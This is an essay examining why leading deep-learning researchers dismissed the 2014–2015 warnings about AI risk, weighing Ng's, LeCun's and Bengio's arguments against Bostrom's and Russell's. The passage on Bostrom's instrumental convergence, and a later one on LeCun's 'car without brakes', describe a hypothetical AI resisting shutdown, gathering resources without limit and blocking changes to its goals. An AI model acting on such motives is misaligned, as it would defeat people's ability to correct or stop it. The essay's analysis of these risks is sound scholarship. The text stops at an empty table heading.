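# Why leading deep-learning researchers dismissed the AI risk warnings of 2014–2015, and what that shows about the causes of the alarm

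## What happened in 2014–2015, and why is it puzzling?

In 2014 and 2015, several well-known people in science and business warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity. They included the physicist Stephen Hawking, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. The warnings came during a run of successes for deep learning, a way of building AI systems that had overtaken its rivals within a few years. Yet some of the people behind those successes, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, said publicly that there was little to worry about.

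### Deep learning and the results that made news

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer does simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before, and the last layer produces an answer such as "corgi". The answer depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which nobody sets by hand. Training runs a small batch of examples through the network, measures how wrong the answers are, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this with the next batch. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) describes this procedure and a way to speed it up. Over many rounds, the layers come to pick out increasingly general features, which *Deep Learning for Computer Vision* describes as learning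 "multiple levels of abstraction".

The idea was decades old. According to *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a long New Yorker article on the AI debate, data and cheap, powerful processors made for video games became more plentiful from about 2010. Performance jumped without any deep theoretical advance.

Image recognition gives the clearest numbers. In an annual contest that began in 2010, teams trained systems on the same 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection, then used them to sort new photographs into 1,000 categories. A system could offer five labels per photograph, and it made an error if none was right. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a deep network first won, and to 6.7% in 2014.

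The figure of about 5% for human error on the same task comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) and describes one person, who had practised on the categories beforehand and got 5.1% wrong on a sample of 1,500 images. A second person got 12.0% wrong on a smaller sample. "Human level" here therefore meant the score of one well-practised person, who in September 2014 still made fewer errors than the best machine.

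Machines beat the human error rate in February 2015. A Microsoft team reported an error rate of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), and Ioffe and Szegedy, at Google, reported 4.8%. The Microsoft team added that its result on this one dataset did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general. Its system could tell apart bird species that most people cannot name, but missed the label "letter opener" about half the time.

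Another much-discussed result came from DeepMind, a British company that set out to build a general artificial intelligence. In December 2013 Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The network received the pixels on the screen and the score, and no information about the rules. It learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error from a reward. For each screen *s* and each possible move *a* it kept an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the points still to come. After each move it shifted that estimate toward

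*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*),

where *r* is the reward it had just received, *s′* is the next screen, the maximum runs over the moves *a′* available there, and *γ* is a discount that makes distant points count for less. Mostly it chose the move with the highest estimate, and now and then it tried a random one. The design of the network and the learning method stayed the same from game to game.

| Game | Network, average score | Human expert, median score |
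|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q\*bert | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 28,010 |

The system beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games, and on three it beat a human expert who had spent about two hours on each game. It fell far short of the expert on Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which Mnih and colleagues said was because these games require long-term strategies. Google bought the company within weeks, reportedly for half a billion dollars. The hard games took longer, and no deep-learning system beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual test set until *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020).

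Automatic image captioning arrived sooner than at least one expert expected. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an MIT researcher, told an interviewer that describing the content of an image would be among the hardest things for a machine to do, and that the necessary research would take at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) described the system, which combined techniques from image recognition and machine translation. On a standard measure of how much a caption's wording overlaps with captions written by people, it scored 59 on one dataset. The previous best score was 25, and people score around 69. Poggio remained unconvinced, and told Khatchadourian that the system had learned associations between objects and words but did not understand what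 it saw.

### The warnings

Each of these was a capability result, meaning a published or demonstrated advance in what AI systems can do. The warnings fall in among them:

- 1 May 2014. Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an opinion piece in The Independent. To dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, wrote Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*, might be "our worst mistake in history".
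- 24 October 2014. Musk, answering a question from the audience at MIT, guessed that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat", as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported. The remark that travelled furthest was his comparison of AI research to "summoning the demon", which gave Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, a headline three days later.
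- 2 December 2014. Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* records the occasion: a question about the new software that helped him to speak.
- 28 January 2015. Gates, in a public question-and-answer session on the website Reddit, placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) covered it the same day. He expected the danger to arrive a few decades after machines had taken over many jobs, and he cited his agreement with Musk.

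Both ImageNet results with error rates below the human figure appeared after Gates spoke, so they cannot have prompted any of these four statements. The captioning results also came too late to have prompted Musk's remark at MIT. The Atari result and the steep fall in image-recognition errors from 2012 on came before all four statements.

We can learn less from the occasions of the warnings than from their dates. In the three later cases somebody else raised the subject, and none of the questions concerned a new result. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* reports that Gates was asked outright how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. But people who are asked about one thing can have been thinking about another for months, as Hawking plainly had. The May article does mention technical progress, but the landmarks it lists are self-driving cars,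 a computer's win at the quiz show Jeopardy! and the assistants on mobile phones, all of which a newspaper reader would have heard of.

Musk had been an early investor in DeepMind, according to the web page *Worries Musk*, so he may have seen its work more closely than the public did.

### The argument about superintelligence

In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which Musk promoted on Twitter and Gates recommended. The book is about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field) and the existential risk it might pose, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

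Bostrom had already set out the core of the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of this skill could go with more or less any final goal, even one as empty as calculating the digits of pi. His instrumental convergence thesis adds that some intermediate aims serve almost any final goal. A machine calculating pi has a reason to resist being switched off, since it would then calculate no more digits. It has a reason to gather resources, with no obvious point at which to stop, since more computers yield more digits. It also has a reason to keep people from changing its goal, since it would then neglect the old one. A capable system with badly specified goals could therefore come into conflict with people without bearing them ill will, because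 they might interfere with it and because they occupy, and consist of, matter it could use. None of this requires the system to be conscious or have feelings.

The argument concerns what a very capable system would have reason to do if someone built one. It doesn't address whether or when anyone will. Bostrom allows that designers might succeed in giving a superintelligence humane values, though he thinks a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi is probably easier to make. He also grants that rivalry between several such systems would complicate the argument. The paper appeared in May 2012 and doesn't rely on any capability result. Nor does an older idea, the intelligence explosion. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine cleverer than its makers could design a still better machine, which could do the same again, until human intelligence was far behind. Hawking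 gave the BBC a very similar explanation, that AI would redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held people back.

### The puzzle

In November 2015, Khatchadourian wrote that the people who were not worried about AI risk "tend to work in artificial intelligence". This is puzzling if the new results caused the alarm, because we would then expect the most alarm among the researchers who build machine-learning systems, especially those who had produced the results.

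Researchers could be surprised by progress and remain calm, so indifference to the results does not explain why they dismissed the warnings. Russell said that almost every colleague he had talked to could point to progress they had not expected. Poggio had just seen a twenty-year forecast fail in a month, but he did not change his view of what machines understood.

The puzzle rests on an observation and an expectation, and both are open to doubt. The observation is a journalist's impression, not a count. The same article describes practitioners who took the risk seriously, notably Russell, and mentions a January 2015 open letter in which many prominent researchers called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". The expectation is that knowing more about a result should make a person more worried by it. But someone who reads the Atari paper finds the Seaquest score in the same table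 as the Breakout score, and may be less impressed than someone who has only heard that a computer taught itself to play video games better than people.

"Caused" is also too loose a word for the question. Here, a trigger is something without which a group's alarm would not have risen when it did. The definition refers to a group because Musk, newspaper readers and AI researchers may have had different triggers. It refers to a time because the reason a person worries may not explain when the worry began. Someone might worry entirely because of an argument that had been in print since 2012, while something else explains why they started worrying in 2014. An alarm can have several triggers if each was necessary for it to rise when it did. A trigger need not be a good reason for alarm, and identifying it does not show that the alarm was mistaken.

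The technical results enter this list twice, because an advance and the public's awareness of it can come years apart. The AI institute at the University of Georgia drew that distinction at the time. The University of Georgia's *Super-AI years away, if ever, but people still worry* (2015) held that 2014 had brought no grand theoretical breakthrough, and that many of the advances then having an effect were years old. What was new, on its account, was that people had noticed, through speech recognition and translation in everyday products and through the purchases of AI companies by Google and Facebook. The candidates are these:

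- The results themselves: the alarm rose because of what the systems could do, as a person able to judge the technical work would have understood it.
- The results as outsiders read them: the alarm rose because news reports, consumer products and company purchases gave people without that expertise the impression that human-level AI, able to do roughly everything people can do, was coming closer.
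- The arguments: the alarm rose because Bostrom's book and the writing behind it persuaded people that a superintelligence would be hard to control, whatever the latest systems could do.
- Prominent endorsement: the alarm rose because famous people lent their names to the worry, as when Musk's remarks at MIT set off a flurry of articles and Gates, three months later, gave his agreement with Musk as part of his answer.

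## What did Ng, LeCun and the other sceptics say, and do their arguments hold?

Ng, LeCun and the others mostly gave their reasons briefly in interviews, and other people then repeated the most quotable line out of context. In the full interviews, the sceptics made several separate claims, some much stronger than others, and agreed with the worried side more than the headlines suggested.

### Ng and the planet Mars

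Andrew Ng had taught machine learning at Stanford and started the Google Brain project, and in 2014 he became chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Garling (2015), in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, published his first answer to that winter's warnings on 2 February, five days after Gates spoke. Ng wrote that fears of "evil killer robots" were overblown because intelligence is different from sentience, and software can gain intelligence without being about to become sentient. He thought the talk distracted people from the threat to jobs, such as those of America's 3.5 million truck drivers.

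Mars came up later that month in an interview with the news site Fusion, now online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Siegel (2015) linked to it under the same title on the robotics site Robohub on 27 February. When the interviewer began with Musk and Hawking, Ng replied that people who were shipping AI products, himself included, saw no realistic path from their current software to software that turns evil. Asked about lesser kinds of mischief, he returned to sentience and said most of the people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to it.

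The interviewer then asked Ng whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years if progress continued and computers kept getting faster. Ng said that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". His evidence was machine translation. Programs that translated English into Chinese had by then processed nearly all the texts that exist in both languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of that material. He inferred that humans must learn very differently. As the interviewer pointed out in print, this did not answer the question, because the need for new ideas does not establish whether they can be found within 40 years.

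Ng brought up Mars only after this, to explain why he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil. He said he did not work on overpopulation on Mars for the same reason. In some hundreds of years people may have colonised the planet, and crowding and pollution there may be killing them, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. He said he didn't know, and that it was too far away for him to see how to work on it productively. Again, he was more worried about job losses.

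Ng repeated the comparison for at least two years, changing it over that time. In *Andrew Ng* (2015), a second interview by Garling from that spring, he asked how anyone could "productively worry" about crowding on a planet where nobody has set foot. In the same answer, he said he did not know what would happen in the next five years. A blog post, *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), gives another version from 2015, which includes the phrase "a race of killer robots in the far future". That version, too, is about what Ng himself works on.

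By March 2016, Ng's Mars comparison applied to everybody. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes him telling a San Francisco conference that "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". The line no longer included his original reason, that he could see no productive work to do. He added that he didn't object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one. At Stanford a year later, he said the worry was "a little bit like" overpopulation on Mars (Lynch, 2017), and he accused the people who hyped evil AI of whitewashing job losses. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) then quoted a version that ends "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out".

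That ending adds a new and much bolder claim. Someone who cannot see how to work on a problem today may still run out of time to solve it later. It is hard to tell from reports like these how much Ng's own view had hardened and how much reporters had cut from it.

Ng made his most careful technical case in between, in September 2015, when Harris (2015) interviewed him for Fortune in *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*. Ng said that almost all the economic value of AI came from supervised learning, in which a system is shown many inputs paired with the right outputs and learns to produce the output from the input. For example, it learns to tell whether an email is spam or to transcribe an audio clip. He said that people learn in many other ways, particularly by picking up facts about the world just by looking at it, without being given the answers, and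 that the programs that attempted this (unsupervised learning) were "incredibly rudimentary". He gave this narrowness as one reason why the hype about superintelligence was overblown. He also guessed that the fear had just passed its peak, but said he might be wrong.

### LeCun, Bengio and the founders of Vicarious

Yann LeCun directed AI research at Facebook and had developed the kind of neural network that won the ImageNet contests. He was sceptical before the warnings appeared. Piatetsky (2014) interviewed him in February 2014, more than two months before Hawking's article in The Independent. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, Piatetsky asked whether AI would reach the "singularity", a point of runaway progress that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted. LeCun said that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time" and would eventually rival people, but that AI researchers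 had repeatedly underestimated the difficulty. He said that a new method feels like an open highway, but the driver is really in a car park in thick fog, with a brick wall at the far end. He listed five methods, starting with the perceptrons of the 1950s, that had met with boundless optimism and then a backlash, and said that deep learning might be next.

He also doubted the curve. Progress that looks exponential may be following a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off. The standard formula is

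*x*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed and *t*₀ is the midpoint. Long before *t*₀ the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and *x*(*t*) is almost exactly *L* e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)), which is ordinary exponential growth. Someone who has seen only the early stretch can't read off the ceiling. This is a good objection to a singularity. It is a weaker one to superintelligence, because LeCun gave no reason to put the ceiling near human ability, and Bostrom's argument needs only a machine far more capable than people, not one that improves for ever.

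A year later LeCun told IEEE Spectrum that his least favourite description of deep learning was that it "works just like the brain". Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical* reprints his explanation that this description makes the subject seem magical, which leads to hype. He added that AI had been through several "winters", when interest and money dried up, because people had claimed things they couldn't deliver. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes him saying in the same interview that questions about the singularity were "so far out that we can write science fiction about it".

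LeCun gave his fullest answer on the risk itself to the journalist Erik Sofge. Sofge had sent questions to LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, and Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix, the founders of the start-up Vicarious, for Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), which came out within days of Gates's remark. He wrote that he had picked them for their experience with machine learning and not for any opinions they had published. LeCun called Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted". In a reply that Slate Star Codex quotes at length, LeCun clarified that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". He wanted AI ethics panels, like the bioethics panels set up before genetic engineering came into wide use, but added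 that there was quite a bit of time.

Readers could not easily have guessed that answer from the headline above it. Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, cited the passage as evidence that the best-known sceptic and the people he was supposedly refuting wanted much the same thing, namely a few capable people working on the early parts of the problem and no panic. LeCun and Bengio had also signed the January open letter. The two camps still disagreed to some extent. According to a reader's summary in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum discussion ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI"), LeCun said in a recorded talk that people should discuss the risk but not act on it yet, partly because the public overestimated it.

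LeCun sounded far more dismissive in a February 2016 Facebook post, which *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces in full. He wrote that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely and that any risk of one was at least a few decades away. Robots could take over the world only if engineers made many stupid mistakes at once, he said, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off and no brakes. If someone did build a malevolent general AI, he argued, other people could build a narrow AI designed only to destroy it. He put the whole post between tags that marked it as not really serious. The joke was evidently the last argument, as he noted that he had said the rest in public several times before.

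Bengio, who led a large deep-learning group at the University of Montreal, was milder. In January 2016 he told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress in AI, much of which came from years of small steps and from more data and computing power. Asked whether an AI could start to improve itself and slip out of control, he said "It's not how AI is built these days" and explained that a learning system improves slowly, from millions of examples, and in very specialised ways. "Really, our machines are dumb," he said. He wanted better unsupervised learning, and thought the field would have to combine deep learning with reasoning and logic. But when Knight asked whether it was important to think about the eventual consequences now, he said "Absolutely", and named military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs as nearer worries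 than a takeover.

One of the researchers in Popular Science said the field would be "baffled" if it built a machine with the intelligence of a mouse in the near future. In 2012, Bengio had likewise said that a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, "but ask me ...". University Affairs' *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'* (2024), an article about his later alarm, quotes the remark.

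Musk had invested in Vicarious to "keep an eye" on AI, and had said that the leading AI companies were taking great steps to ensure safety. Sofge asked Phoenix what Vicarious was doing to guard against superintelligence, and reported that it was doing nothing. Phoenix's co-founder gave the reasons in *Artificial Intelligence Is Going to Make the World 'Thrive'* (George, 2016). He argued that human-level AI would come slowly, through many steps that researchers would probably share and celebrate as they reached them. He also rejected the popular idea of a robot that dries up a spill and goes on to dry up the oceans, because a machine clever enough to find a way to do that would almost certainly be clever enough to understand why it was a problem. Even so, he noted with approval that Vicarious had contributed to the open letter and to the research agenda published with it.

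### Five claims

Another sceptic, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, held that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy" and so assumes that a smart computer will have a will of its own. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a blog post by the technologist Ramez Naam, quoted him alongside LeCun and Ng. Together, the sceptics made five claims, though each emphasised some more than others.

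| Claim | Who made it, and how |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI is far off | Ng: evil AI is perhaps hundreds or thousands of years away. LeCun: no risk for a few decades at least. George: many years and fundamental discoveries away. Bengio: much more science to do |
| No known path leads there | Ng and Bengio: supervised learning is too narrow. LeCun: the highway may end at a wall |
| Nothing useful can be done yet | Ng. LeCun wanted precautions and guidelines |
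| Intelligence does not bring a will to dominate | Etzioni and LeCun. Ng made a related point about sentience |
| Hype harms the field | LeCun: it brings on AI winters. Ng: it distracts from job losses |

LeCun and Ng disagree widely in the first row, although newspapers could quote both as saying "not soon". A few decades is within the lifetime of most people who read LeCun's post, so someone who believed him would have had a reason to prepare that someone who believed Ng's "thousands of years" did not.

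### The distance and the missing path

Muehlhauser, who had until recently run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation devoted to AI risk, agreed with LeCun that the danger was probably decades away. He said that he and Bostrom had always said this, and complained that LeCun wrote as though he were contradicting somebody. Gates had also put the danger a few decades away. LeCun's point about timing therefore answers only people who expect superintelligence soon.

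In *Of myths and moonshine*, Stuart Russell (2014) used a story from physics to challenge those who saw no conceivable risk from AI for centuries. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed getting useful power from atoms as moonshine. Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of the chain reaction, in which a neutron splits or transforms a nucleus, the nucleus gives off more than one neutron, and each of these strikes another nucleus. Less than twenty-four hours passed between Rutherford's denial and Szilard's invention, Russell wrote. His essay appeared three months before Ng talked about Mars.

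The story shows that the best expert in a field can be completely wrong about what is possible, with no warning. One story can't show how often that happens, and Russell chose this one because it is so striking. LeCun's list of five methods that disappointed their inventors points the other way, and it comes from AI itself. Szilard also had only an idea. He did not know which element would sustain the reaction, nobody discovered nuclear fission until the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. So the story is strong evidence against inferring "there is no path soon" from "we know of no path". It is weaker evidence against the belief that a working machine takes time, though the nine years from Szilard's idea to the reactor are far fewer than Ng's hundreds.

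*Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) pointed out that AI scientists know how to build practical systems but are not specialists in long-term forecasting. Their record of predicting progress in their own field was mixed at best. Ng spoke from direct knowledge when he said what a translation program could not do, but his "hundreds of years" was a guess, and he presented it as one. The forecasts of Russell and anyone else in the field who thought human-level AI was near deserve less weight for the same reason.

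Ng's argument from translation is the only one in which a sceptic reasoned from a measured result. Machines had seen far more text than any human translator and still translated worse, so Ng was right to infer that people learn differently. But to conclude that human-level AI needs new algorithms, he also had to assume that the machines' wasteful way of learning could not reach human performance even with more data, more computing power or a better-designed network. He gave no argument for this. He also told Harris that much of the recent progress came from bigger computers and more data, which he compared to a rocket's engine and fuel, though he said this opinion was unpopular among academics. If he was right, the lack of a new idea was poor evidence that progress would stop. Ng could answer that a larger system still only learns to map an input X to an output Y, and that no quantity of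 labelled examples can replace the other ways in which people learn. Neither side could settle this by experiment in 2015.

Bengio's remark about self-improvement has a similar limit. He was right that a network in training adjusts its parameters slowly and for one narrow task, but Good's intelligence explosion starts from a machine that designs its successor, which is a different process. Bengio showed that no such machine existed in 2016, but nobody had claimed that one did.

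### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Etzioni and LeCun thought the alarm depended on the mistaken assumption that a clever machine must also be ambitious, as clever people sometimes are. Bostrom agreed that this was a mistake, and his orthogonality thesis doesn't support the idea that a smart machine will want power for its own sake. He worries instead about the instrumental aims, which arise whatever the machine's goal.

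That argument doesn't depend on sentience either. A chess program has no feelings about its king, but it defends the king because positions in which it loses the king score badly. Ng may well have been right that nobody was on a path to sentience, but he was answering films more than Bostrom. One commenter in the forum discussion of his remarks separated three questions: whether the danger is imminent, whether intelligence and goals can vary independently, and whether the Hollywood picture is realistic. Ng had rejected imminence and the Hollywood picture, but the commenter could not tell what he thought about intelligence and goals.

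Muehlhauser made the same complaint about LeCun's Facebook post. LeCun assumed a general AI "specifically designed to be malevolent", but Muehlhauser knew of no one who was worried about malevolence. He quoted Russell's explanation of the actual worry, which is that a system maximising an objective that depends on only *k* of its *n* variables will often set the rest to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result can be very bad.

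A toy case with two variables shows why. A system divides 10 units of water between a factory, which receives *x*, and a river, which receives *y*, so that *x* + *y* = 10. Its objective is the factory's output, which rises with *x*. The river does not appear in the objective. The best solution is therefore *x* = 10 and *y* = 0, which leaves the river dry even though the objective does not reward harming it. The designers can easily fix this case by adding *y* to the objective. Russell is concerned about a very capable system that acts on the whole world, where people care about many things and nobody has written them all down.

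George's example of the robot and the oceans partly answers this kind of case. A machine that could dry up the oceans could surely predict that people would object. But it could predict the objection and still give it no weight, and the optimiser in the toy case would act the same even if someone taught it all about fish. George made a better point when he predicted that researchers would have to solve common sense, including the ability to grasp what a request really means, before they got anywhere near human-level AI. If so, designers would have the means to make a machine follow the intention behind an instruction, and the remaining question would be whether they managed to use them.

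That brings in LeCun's car without brakes, which I think is the most serious argument in his post, jokes or no jokes.

LeCun was talking about engineers rather than machines. He argued that several things would have to go wrong together, which made the combination very improbable. If three mistakes each had a one in ten chance and were independent, all three would happen together once in a thousand cases. But on Bostrom's account the mistakes are not independent, because a capable system with a badly chosen goal has a motive to keep anyone from switching it off. The first mistake therefore makes the safeguards more likely to fail, and the combined chance could be much closer to one in ten than to one in a thousand. LeCun did not address this point in the post. Bostrom, however, had not shown that competent engineers would make the first mistake and fail to catch it while the system was still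 weak.

### Hype

LeCun had complained about hype since at least the start of the deep-learning boom. In 2013 he wrote that "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades", in a post that Slate Star Codex quotes via an article in Slate. The historical warning is fair, but the earlier collapses followed broken promises of success, and nobody cut funding because a philosopher had predicted disaster. Still, promises of success and predictions of disaster both encourage the public to think that powerful AI is close, and a disappointed public may not distinguish between them.

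Ng's version of the argument was that talk of killer robots crowds out discussion of jobs. He assumed that attention to one subject comes at the expense of the other. He may have been right, but he offered no evidence, and Gates had raised both subjects in a single answer. Whether a warning does harm also has no bearing on whether it is true. Hype is a reason to speak carefully about the risk, as LeCun did in his answer to Popular Science.

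### Could anyone have done something useful in 2015?

Even if human-level AI is probably far off, putting off safety research is justified only if the delay is safe. Suppose that the research needed to make human-level AI safe takes 20 years, and that there is a 20% chance of human-level AI within 20 years. Assuming for simplicity that the chance is the same every year, it is about 1.1% a year, and the median arrival date, when the total chance reaches one half, is 62 years away. Most people would see that as a problem for later, but even if the research started now, there would be a 20% chance of human-level AI arriving before it was finished.

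| Research begins | Research ends | Chance that human-level AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 20 | 20% |
| In 20 years | Year 40 | 36% |
| In 42 years, just in time for the median date | Year 62 | 50% |

Even starting immediately would be too late one time in five, and waiting 20 years raises that chance by 16 percentage points. That chance depends on the early part of the distribution, and the median gives little information about it.

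Ng would reject the 20%. With a median of 300 years and a constant yearly chance, the figure for the first 20 years falls to 4.5%, which is still not negligible for a catastrophe. But a constant chance overstates the probability of early arrival if several discoveries have to come one after another. If there must be three in sequence, each with its own constant yearly chance, the same 300-year median gives less than 0.1% for the first 20 years. The claim about the missing path therefore matters, because a researcher who is confident that several big ideas are still lacking has a good reason to think an early arrival very unlikely. The dispute is then about how confident anyone was entitled to be.

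The Mars comparison is also misleading because people would see overpopulation coming. A colony of 1,000 people that doubled every 25 years, faster than the world's population has ever grown, would take about 500 years to reach a billion. George expected similar warning with AI, from public milestones along the way. Alexander thought much of the real disagreement was on this point, between those who would deal with the problem when it arose and those who feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it so fast that only work done beforehand would help.

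This arithmetic doesn't address Ng's original reason, "I don't know how to productively work on that." The table assumes that all research begun now will apply to the systems people eventually build. If only half of the first 20 years' work applied, the researchers would finish in year 30, and the chance of being too late would be 28% instead of 20%. If none of it applied, they would finish in year 40, as if they had waited. Ng's reason is a claim about how much of the early work would apply, which a forecast of dates can't refute.

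Ng's statement was reasonable in February 2015. One participant in the forum discussion, which was mostly unfriendly to him, thought it accurate even for someone who had looked into the subject. There was little work to look into. In August of that year GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) listed two institutes with budgets of about $1 million a year each, a couple of newer organisations, and $10 million that Musk had given for research grants. Russell wrote that the research questions were only "beginning to be formulated", and his examples, the foundations of rationality and the provable properties of agents, were problems for a logician or a decision theorist. Ng trained networks on data and measured their errors, so he would have needed a system that showed some form of the danger and a way to score it. As late as 2018 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who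 wanted much more research on controlling AI, said it was lacking because systems had only just become able to do "anything interesting at all" (interview quoted in AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*).

Suitable material for an experiment arguably already existed. DeepMind's Atari player maximised a score, and anyone could have asked what such a system does when a higher score isn't what the designer intended, which is a small-scale version of Russell's problem. But only a researcher already looking for an experiment would have seen one there, and Ng had told Higginbotham's audience that he was content to leave that search to others.

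## Which practitioners took the warnings seriously, and since when?

Some AI researchers had worried about superintelligence for years before Ng first compared such worries to fear of overpopulation on Mars, and a few of them had helped produce the results that made news. The best-known collection of their views is Scott Alexander's list, published on Slate Star Codex in May 2015. He was responding to articles in Popular Science, Fusion and Marginal Revolution, which he thought had quoted the same few sceptics without mentioning that anyone in the field disagreed.

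### Alexander's list

Alexander listed twelve people, ten of them alive at the time. He included only prestigious researchers in AI and machine learning, by which he meant full professors with many highly cited papers and respected scientists at large companies. He also required each to have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI".

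The "and/or" is a serious weakness because someone can expect machines to overtake humanity without being alarmed. Hans Moravec, a roboticist formerly at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as our heirs. Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, told a conference in January 2015 that future AIs "will not be under our control" and that conventional humans would inevitably matter less. He wanted laws and institutions to make this turn out well, but thought anyone who made superintelligent slaves would end up with superintelligent adversaries. Marcus Hutter, a theorist, predicted that the value of an individual life would suddenly drop, and presented this more as a forecast than a warning. Andrew Davison, who works on robot vision, took the singularity very seriously but declined to say much about it beyond that he was not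 in the "super-optimistic camp".

That leaves five living researchers who plainly described a danger: Stuart Russell, David McAllester, Shane Legg, Steve Omohundro and Murray Shanahan. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, might be a sixth. When someone asked him about AI risk on Reddit, he said that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable".

The two dead men on the list were Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, but as Khatchadourian pointed out, he didn't say whether this would be good or bad. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Alexander's quotation stops just before that proviso, which is the part about risk. Their remarks show that the idea is old, but they aren't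 evidence of what researchers thought in 2015.

Some of the other evidence is second-hand. Alexander took Moravec's and Shanahan's views from the Amazon descriptions of their books, and one of Sutton's predictions from a book by the television host Glenn Beck. Three of the ten living researchers are also not independent of one another, because Hutter was Legg's adviser and Schmidhuber his co-adviser, according to *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the notice of Legg's thesis defence from USI, a Swiss university.

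Alexander's list still serves its original purpose, since Russell alone is enough to refute the claim that no real expert worried about superintelligence. But the list can't show how common the worry was, because Alexander went looking for people with these views, and he thanked staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which also works on such risks, for their help. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, a summary of the list for FLI, overlooked this selection effect when she concluded that AI researchers agree that hype is bad and research into the risks is good.

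One of Alexander's readers suspected a second selection effect. He wrote that plenty of astrophysicists believe in microbes on Mars, probably because people optimistic about such things are more likely to become astrophysicists. AI might attract believers in superintelligence in the same way. Alexander replied that people could distrust worried researchers as biased, as long as they did not also dismiss worried outsiders as ignorant, because doing both would leave nobody to trust. Another reader answered that both groups could be untrustworthy for different reasons. That is logically possible, but the suspicion of bias applies equally to the sceptics, whose careers also depended on AI.

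### Who was worried before 2012

A researcher who was already worried before deep learning first won the ImageNet competition, in 2012, must have had a reason other than that win. The table gives the earliest dated statement found for each of the ten living researchers and for Legg's two co-founders at DeepMind. The first four rows list the people closest to the new results.

| Name | Work | What the person said | Earliest date |
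|---|---|---|---|
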